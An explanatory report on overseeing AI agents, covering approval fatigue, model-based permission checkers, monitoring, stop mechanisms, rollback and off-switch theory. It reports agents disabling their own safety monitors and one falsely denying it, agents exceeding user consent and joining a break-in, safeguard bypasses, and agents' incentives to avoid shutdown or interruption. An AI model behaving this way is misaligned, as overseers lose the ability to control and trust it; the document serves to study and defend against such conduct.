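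Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent, and another described generating code without reading it when a deadline was three hours away.

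About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Nearly all were more willing to allow read-only access. About 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative rights. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the testers' results give reason to doubt that they review requests as carefully as they say. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers can give risky requests some attention if routine ones don't use it up.

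### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of automation", a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about its current state. They are then least able to take over in the rare emergencies they are still employed to handle.

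Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that effective oversight requires slow, deliberate thought, while a stream of mostly harmless requests encourages fast, habitual approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals even when they are wrong, makes this worse. So does anchoring, because people who see the agent's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it. Over months, reviewers lose the knowledge that would let them recognise a mistake, and a new clerk who has only approved the agent's work may never acquire it.

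Studies of automation and of AI assistants have measured overreliance and reduced vigilance, and Anthropic's testers show how poor attention to approval prompts can be. But the claim that months of supervising agents make someone a worse supervisor is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. Some of the evidence they cite comes from personal accounts and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, neither of which measures how well anyone supervises an agent. The testers' attention declined within a single session and might recover after a night's sleep.

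They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent summary will reward agents for writing fluent summaries. This is a hypothesis, but some designs already use approvals in a related way. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a system that learns when a coding agent should check in with its user. In its evaluation, a simulated user who had approved 95% of requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, although security-sensitive files still required a check. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

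Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to maintain reviewers' attention and skill. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate the work, have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and make sure the person approving an output does not benefit from it. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

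The invoice company could estimate d by planting errors. If it slips 20 false invoices into the queue over a month and the manager catches 6, d is about 0.3, and the company knows that its gate is weak before a real fraud gets through. However, this is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may start looking for the planted errors instead of real ones. Extra questions and records also slow each review, so they make sense only if fewer cases reach the gate.

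Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act while a plan is still unfolding. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some support to another objection, that better interfaces will solve the problem, since better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half. But its sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so it cannot show whether reviewers would still read the extra information after several weeks.

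### Letting a model approve routine actions

A company can instead have a model approve routine actions and refer the rest to a person. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, when the agent still asked by default about every file write and shell command. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from a later release.

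In auto mode, file reads, file searches and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a separate model, the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it runs again on the same information and reasons before it answers.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. Anthropic designed it this way so that an agent could not persuade it to approve an action and an attacker's hidden instructions would not reach it. The drawback is that its input may not show where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

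When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input.

Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the acceptable ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The second look mainly reduces unnecessary blocks. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions but missed only 6.6% of the excessive ones.

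In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers had judged. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone ahead. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

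Two outside tests used requests that were deliberately vague about which files, jobs or services the agent could touch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that 81% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, partly because the agent often made its changes by editing project files, which auto mode does not check. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. Their checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The results for Claude Code vary enormously with the test:

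| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Unacceptable actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, checked actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, permitted scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The last row explains much of the variation. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits it to delete only that user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues studied across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. Stronger checking models did not reliably help, because no model can apply a rule it has never seen. Once the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, all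 three checkers made far fewer errors of both kinds, and the agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions. The person who made the request usually knows what the agent is allowed to do, an advantage of human approval that a low catch rate can hide.

Suppose a checker reviews all 400 of the invoice company's daily payments, of which 2 are wrong. At Anthropic's rates, it would let through an average of 0.34 wrong payments a day and block about 1.6 correct ones. At the rates for vague requests in the study by Yang and colleagues, it would let through 1.1 wrong payments and block 147 correct ones, leaving a person with most of a day's work. Coding results won't transfer exactly to payments, but a company that writes down who may be paid, how much and for what will probably get a better checker as well as better permissions.

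Other researchers have tried giving the checker better evidence. A command such as "rebuild the project" may be harmless in one folder and delete the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records its effects, and has a model compare them with the user's task. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the earlier state if not. On tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper and at least 35.3% of the time with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was safe.

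This works because a computer can restore a folder to its earlier state. Caper blocks outgoing network connections during the trial run, since it cannot reverse anything that leaves the isolated environment. A bank transfer has to leave that environment, so the invoice company has to decide on it without a trial run.

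## Monitoring during and after an agent's work

Most of the invoice agent's actions don't go through an approval gate. It can read mail, look up suppliers, make small payments and change a supplier's email address without approval. Monitoring can cover these actions too.

### What there is to observe

Tool calls are the easiest part of an agent's work to record, because they all pass through the harness. If an agent called a tool to change a supplier's email address, the record would show the time, the supplier, the new address and which agent made the call, but not why the agent made it or whether the database really changed.

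The systems an agent affects often keep their own records. The supplier database can list every edit, and the bank statement shows every payment that left the account, including any the agent did not report. The company needs these records because tools may act outside what the agent's own monitoring covers, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

When several agents work together, a harmful instruction may travel in the messages between them. In Alhindi's experiment, an attacker's note reached the coordinating agent this way. Someone monitoring only the tool calls would have seen a bank account change with no apparent cause.

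Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they choose a step. For the email address, the reasoning might read "the supplier has new contact details, so I will update the record". Of these kinds of evidence, reasoning gives the most direct account of a motive but is also the hardest to verify.

In some ways, agents are easier to observe than human staff. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can have agents record their activities automatically and in detail, whereas a clerk leaves no trace of most things he looks up. But according to the six agencies, agents' logs are often so long, repetitive and loosely structured that it is hard to find anything meaningful in them.

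### Who or what does the watching

A fixed rule finds a pattern that someone has described in advance. The invoice company could have software raise an alert whenever a supplier's email address and bank account both change within 30 days. That would catch the fraud with the planted address, but it would also flag a few suppliers who really had moved offices and changed banks. Rules take few resources to run and anyone can read them, but they miss patterns their writers did not think of.

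A statistical detector learns what an agent's activity normally looks like and flags departures from it. If the agent usually edits three supplier records a day and one morning edits forty, the detector raises an alert even though nobody wrote a rule about it. But unusual activity is often harmless, such as a burst of edits at the end of the financial year. The detector will also miss errors that were already common in the activity it learned from.

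Another model can read an email exchange and judge whether the agent's response made sense, which neither of these can do. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to check actions before they run, and a company can also use one to review complete records afterward. Checking with a model costs more than using a rule, and the model's mistakes are harder to predict.

People can then examine the cases that software has flagged. The agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and using several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with the system logs. Independence is important because a monitor that reads only the agent's summary will repeat any mistake in it.

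### Blocking, alerting and later review

Some live monitors can hold an action until they have checked it. They work much like an approval gate with software as the approver, and classifications differ on whether this counts as control or oversight. Holding an action can prevent harm, but each check adds a delay, and false alarms stop legitimate work.

Other live monitors only send an alert while the agent keeps working. The invoice agent makes a payment every 72 seconds, so if a clerk takes ten minutes to respond, about eight more payments go out. At the limit of 5,000 euros each, they could total 40,000 euros. An alert alone is therefore better suited to harm that builds up slowly or someone can reverse.

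Review after the agent's work can't prevent the first loss, but a reviewer who reads a week of records can compare Monday's change of account number with Thursday's payment to that account. The reviewer may also find a way to prevent the next fraud, perhaps with a new rule for the live monitor.

An alert can trigger a response less drastic than shutdown. The agencies suggest automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For instance, the invoice agent could lose its payment tool until a clerk has looked into the alert, but keep reading and sorting the mail.

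### A proposal from 2024 and what followed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and influential scheme for observing agents. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier shows that an agent took part in an interaction. It could be a watermark on an image or data attached to a payment request. Its designers must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions, safety test results and the people responsible for it. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator that hears of a financial scam matches the identifier on the transactions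 to a card, then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Chan and colleagues describe real-time monitoring as mostly automated and note that it can find only problems that are immediately recognisable, such as a leak of sensitive data or a breach of a usage cap. It can also combine information about several agents. If agents colluded to keep prices high, each one's prices might look normal, but the prices would move together. If an agent made very large transactions or ran many sub-agents, a deployer could pause it until the deployer had confirmed the user's approval, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

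Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened. The agent's deployer and the providers of its tools can each keep a log. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the provider's log may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. Logs may have to outlast the agent because some harm emerges slowly. A hiring agent's bias, for example, might become apparent only after years of decisions.

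Privacy is one reason the scheme separates live monitoring from logs. Live monitoring can work without storing the data it examines, and some cloud providers already offered business customers terms without permanent logs. A detailed log of a personal agent's work may amount to a record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the number and detail of the records an investigator can see.

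The scheme works best when a company runs the agent as a service, because that company already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. People who run a downloaded model on their own hardware bypass it. The paper suggests that providers of computing power could detect such agents if they ran on a large scale, but this would miss small deployments.

Companies have since built many of these components. *Agent observability*, documentation from the software vendor TrueFoundry, describes traces that record the agent behind each request, the user it acted for, and each safety check with its result and duration. The product also logs blocked requests, and a series of these may be the first sign that something is wrong. These traces are for the company that runs the agent, whereas Chan and colleagues also wanted regulators and the other party to a transaction to be able to identify agents.

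Recording has become much more common in published designs than ways to act on the records. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and counted how many clearly showed each of several functions:

| Function | Documents that clearly showed it |
|---|---|
| Managing the agent's access to tools | 40 |
| Recording what the agent did | 37 |
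| Placing checkpoints where someone can intervene | 6 |
| Checking results independently of the agent | 4 |
| Recovering from a wrong action | 2 |
| Letting affected people challenge an action | 1 |

The researchers chose documents that were rich in technical detail, and a company may have recovery procedures that it doesn't publish, so the counts don't show how common these functions are in practice. But they do support the researchers' argument that a log is only evidence, and that holding anyone to account also requires someone with the power to question an action and have it corrected. If the invoice agent deletes a small supplier's record, a perfect log on the responsible company's servers doesn't help the supplier find out which company is responsible or how to get the record restored.

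### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor checks all 400 of the invoice agent's daily payments, of which 2 are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong payments and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. On an average day it raises

0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 398 = 1.8 + 19.9 = 21.7 alerts

of which only 1.8, or about 8%, are right. There are so many more correct payments than wrong ones that a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

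Catching more of the wrong payments would hardly change this. The company would have to reduce the false alarms, as the other rows of this table show:

| Wrong payments caught | Correct payments flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 21.7 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 21.9 | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 5.8 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 3.6 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 78% |

The last row shows a typical compromise. A company can usually make a monitor less sensitive, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Here, missed wrong payments rise from 0.2 to 0.6 a day.

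Even the monitor in the first row is worth having. A clerk who spends two minutes on each alert needs about 43 minutes a day, while reviewing every payment would take more than 13 hours. If the clerk instead checked 22 random payments a day, they would find a wrong one only about once every nine days. But the clerk will see eleven false alarms for every real one, and may start dismissing alerts without reading them. If the monitor also blocks the payments it flags, about 20 correct payments a day will be delayed.

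A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 2.6 alerts a day remain, and 62% of them are correct. But the two checks together miss 19% of the wrong payments, up from 10% with one check. In practice, the checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, so more false alarms would remain.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search of Anthropic's records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Software first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one transcript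 in a thousand, people would have had to read 9,200 false alarms.

Anthropic had made the wider search because its first one, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed an incident. The first search had left out a set of test runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August 2026 while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained the incident, which dated from January. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the first search did not include the transcripts of those runs.

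### How developers monitor their own agents

AI companies use agents heavily in their own work, often with access to valuable code and systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its safeguards for internal use into asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions. Asynchronous monitoring includes automated review of agents' records after the fact. Blocking interventions include sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an action.

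The report considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, presumably because later review can do little about harm that nobody can undo. If a model's behaviour conflicts with what people intended (misalignment) in a way that Anthropic knows about, or only in certain contexts, the report concludes that the safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For hidden misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, it concludes only that they are "somewhat likely" to.

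In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

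The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Methods for measuring monitors are also quite new. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it was still developing ways to measure how well automated monitoring works.

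Monitoring only helps with the agents it covers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the August report, lists among its topics an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

Agents can also weaken monitoring in the course of ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases in its internal coding projects. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a program's monitor to match a reference version while moving the program from one project to another, then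 told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the two agents' behaviour. The company thinks they may have been following instructions too eagerly, which it calls "benign" over-persistence, but it has not ruled out a tendency to avoid monitoring. It is developing tests for that tendency and trying to make monitors harder for models to disable.

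Whatever the motive, both agents were able to change the monitoring because their permissions let them. Permissions are easier to fix than the agents' behaviour. A company can run the monitor on a system that the agent cannot edit, and have a person approve any change to the monitor. The six agencies similarly recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### How far to trust written reasoning

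The OpenAI cases show why developers want to read an agent's reasoning. ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. This suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the problem, but OpenAI still could not say why the agents had behaved as they did.

Reasoning is text that the model generates, and it may be a fair account of what influenced the action or may leave out the one detail that mattered. An agent's later statements about its work are not a reliable check either, as the GPT-6 Astra agent's false denial shows; the programmer could have learned the truth by looking at the code.

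Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. If developers score the reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing what it does. A monitor that looks for suspicious passages would then find fewer of them, even if the agent's behaviour had not improved. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report also covers the exposure of reasoning to "grading pressure".

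Agents may also write more text than people can review. *Governing AI Agents* quotes an earlier paper's observation that agents may produce thousands of words per action. If the invoice agent wrote just 1,000 words for each of its 2,000 daily actions, it would produce two million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours to read them, so another model would have to do most of the reading.

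For these reasons, worrying passages in an agent's reasoning are stronger evidence than reassuring ones. If the invoice agent writes that it is paying an account it believes to be fraudulent, the company should stop the payment and investigate. But the company should look for the agent's message to the supplier if the agent writes that it has confirmed the new account with them. The agencies recommend this kind of check, using automated detectors that flag discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its actions.

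### People who review records week after week

People will have to review some of the records that software does not settle, and this work may go on for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied what such work is like by following eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The task resembles reviewing an agent's logs, although the assistant was a chat program that took no actions of its own.

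One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The team also ran workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors had a manageable workload and could do the task in their own way, but they found it repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They rarely learned whether their feedback had changed anything. They talked about the task less and less as the term went on.

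In week nine, the researchers added several features to the software and revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. In the questionnaires, all but one tutor felt more competent at the task than before. The tutors still didn't know whether their individual comments made a difference, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if the comments do not regularly lead to changes.

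The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It covered eight people, one course and about three weeks of the new features, which is too little to show how common these problems are. The filter might make a review less reliable, since someone who reads only the conversations that look interesting will miss errors in the rest. The invoice company could let its clerk choose some of the records and have software pick others at random.

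Faas and colleagues argue that watching a system live would be no easier. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for anyone to follow as they happened. Earlier research has also found that people lose attention when they watch a system that rarely goes wrong. Periodic review let the tutors skip most of the conversations, but it was monotonous.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had criticised it for opposite things in two conversations, and others asked for a common standard. Better software could have shown them where they disagreed, but somebody in charge of the course still had to decide how much help the assistant should give. The invoice company must make similar decisions before its clerk can review anything consistently, such as whether paying a correct invoice three weeks early is an error.

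## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Once the invoice company's clerk has confirmed that an alert is real, someone has to stop the agent and repair what it has already done. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the common term "kill switch" is misleading because a switch is only a device, while stopping an AI system also depends on who may stop what, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Agents are also technically harder to stop because they work across several systems, and a stop in one may leave the activity running in another.

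### What a "kill switch" can mean

"Kill switch" could refer to any of the first six measures below. The seventh, rollback, repairs damage but does not stop the agent. The speeds are rough estimates for a well-organised company.

| Measure | Who can usually use it | How fast it works | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | The user or a supervisor | Seconds, or at the end of the current step | The agent's task and memory, sub-agents, scheduled jobs |
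| Ending its process | Whoever runs the software | Seconds | Scheduled jobs, sub-agents on other machines, half-finished work |
| Withdrawing its credentials | The administrator of each system it uses | Seconds, or once old permissions expire | The running agent, access through other keys |
| Isolating its machine | The network administrator | Seconds to minutes | The running agent, jobs on outside services |
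| Stopping a fleet of agents | The company that runs them | Minutes, given a complete list | Agents missing from the list, jobs on outside services |
| Withdrawing the model | The model's provider | Minutes to hours | Downloaded copies, the harness, credentials, scheduled jobs |
| Rollback | The owner of each affected system | Minutes to days | Everything outside those systems |

None of the seven can recall a message that someone has read or a payment that has reached another bank.

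Suppose the invoice agent has set up a nightly job that pays every invoice due the next day. Ending the agent's process does not stop the job, because a different program runs it, so the job may pay the fraudster again that night. Withdrawing the key to the bank account stops both the agent and the job from paying if they use the same key and the bank checks it at every payment. If the payment system relies on an old authorisation decision, as in the customer support scenario described earlier, the agent can keep paying for a while after the key is withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. The agent receives these credentials only when it needs them, so there is less to withdraw in an emergency.

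An organisation harmed by an agent can usually do less about it than the company that runs the agent. Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's team noticed the break-in and ended it before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI didn't work out that the agents were its own until four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. Cleanup may also not last if the agents are still running. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board.

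When a provider withdraws a model, every agent that depends on it stops, including those that are working properly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone had demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the order, arguing that the weakness was narrow and already known, and restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. If the invoice agent had run on Fable 5, payments would have stopped unless the harness could switch to another model.

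Perez also had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and found no stop of any kind in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. The cases involving agents where a stop had been possible mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out, while cases of economic and informational harm more often lacked the authority. Some laws address the technical gap. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a stop function in high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the postponement of this requirement, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

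### What happens before the stop takes effect

The invoice agent makes 50 payments an hour. If the company takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and 6 minutes to stop the agent, the number of further payments is

50 × (30 + 6) / 60 = 30

In the worst case, an attacker controls all 30 payments and each is for 5,000 euros, the most the agent can pay without approval. The company would lose 150,000 euros, which is under the daily cap of 250,000. Noticing the problem twice as fast would prevent twelve or thirteen of the payments. A switch that worked twice as fast would prevent two or three, and even with an instant switch, 25 would still go through.

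People can also be slow to use a stop button within reach. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He later died. A clerk has more reason to hesitate, since stopping the invoice agent by mistake delays genuine payments and may annoy the finance manager. The company can reduce this hesitation by deciding in advance who may stop the agent and on what evidence. It can also have the agent stop without waiting for a person to act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain.

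The calculation changes if the company can reverse some of the payments. If it can undo a share r of them, the number that remain is

30 × (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, only 6 of the 30 payments cannot be recovered. To get the same result by speed alone, the company would have to notice the problem and stop the agent within about seven minutes.

Holding every payment for an hour before the bank sends it would do even better. When the company stops the agent after 36 minutes, it can still cancel all 30 payments. The hour is a veto window, and few suppliers would mind the delay. But if the company takes 90 minutes to notice the problem and 6 to stop the agent, the agent orders 80 payments, and the company can cancel only the 50 that the bank hasn't sent. The hold therefore has to be longer than the company usually takes to respond.

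The six agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For the invoice agent, this probably means slowing payments to new accounts before improving the switch that stops it.

### Rolling back

To roll back an agent's changes, the company must already have either a saved copy of the affected system or a record of what each change replaced. Restoring Monday's copy of the supplier database is simple, but it erases every correct edit staff have made since. Reversing only the agent's edits avoids this, if the log identifies them and nobody has changed the same fields again.

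Rollback can also make the records inconsistent. Suppose the agent changed an account number on Monday and paid a fraudster on Thursday. If the company restores the database on Friday, it gets back the correct account number without recovering the money, and the database no longer shows why the payment went to the fraudster. The company should therefore copy the altered records before restoring anything.

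Outside its own systems, the company can only try to compensate for what the agent did. It can send suppliers a correction or ask the bank to recall a transfer, but the result depends on how others respond. Few published designs cover even undoing actions inside the company's own systems, as Shi and DiFranzo's count showed.

Deciding what state the agent should leave behind can be hard. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has built, part of the agent has to keep running for hours or days. The invoice agent has a smaller version of this problem. If it stops after making a payment but before recording it, a clerk may pay the same invoice again. A good stop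 would let it finish the record, or at least mark the payment as uncertain.

### The off-switch game

An operator can end an agent's process or withdraw a key without the agent's cooperation. A sufficiently capable agent might still act to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For example, an agent told to maximise a computer system's uptime has a reason to avoid restarts, including those that security updates require.

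*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure what the person wants.

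Say that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5

A person who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by waiting because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

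If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−15) × e = 7 − 11.5e

The value of waiting falls to 2.5, the value of acting, when e is about 0.39. Above that error rate, the robot serves the person better, by its own estimate, if it does not wait. The limit is lower when the robot is more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.75 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.25e, so waiting is better only if the error rate is below about 7%. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the person is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to wait for a person's decision, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch.

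In the model, an inattentive reviewer gives the robot little reason to avoid review, because approval leaves it no worse off than acting without review. The robot has more reason to avoid a reviewer who blocks many good actions. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary requests. Even if all of those ordinary refusals were mistakes, waiting for a reviewer with these refusal rates would be worth about 2.9 in the first example, slightly more than acting.

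The result also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. Only the agent knows which of the two its deletion program suits. These are the values of running the program:

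| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0. If the agent always waits, the person should approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the old program without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm, and waits only with the new one. So an agent with exactly the person's goals may still bypass a perfectly rational person. If the agent can convey everything it knows, it can always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the best agent defer less.

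Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. An agent that is unsure what people want may still have a faulty method of finding out. If its designers told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it might investigate which drugs produce the most satisfaction and would treat people's objections as obstacles. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the agent correctly interprets a shutdown as evidence about the person's wishes.

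### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, going out for a box earns only 0.5 on average. It therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

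Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, has this property. Q-learning evaluates each action by the best action that could follow, so the evaluation doesn't change when a person forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, evaluates an action by what the agent actually did next, including under interruption, and therefore learns to avoid being interrupted. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that could learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

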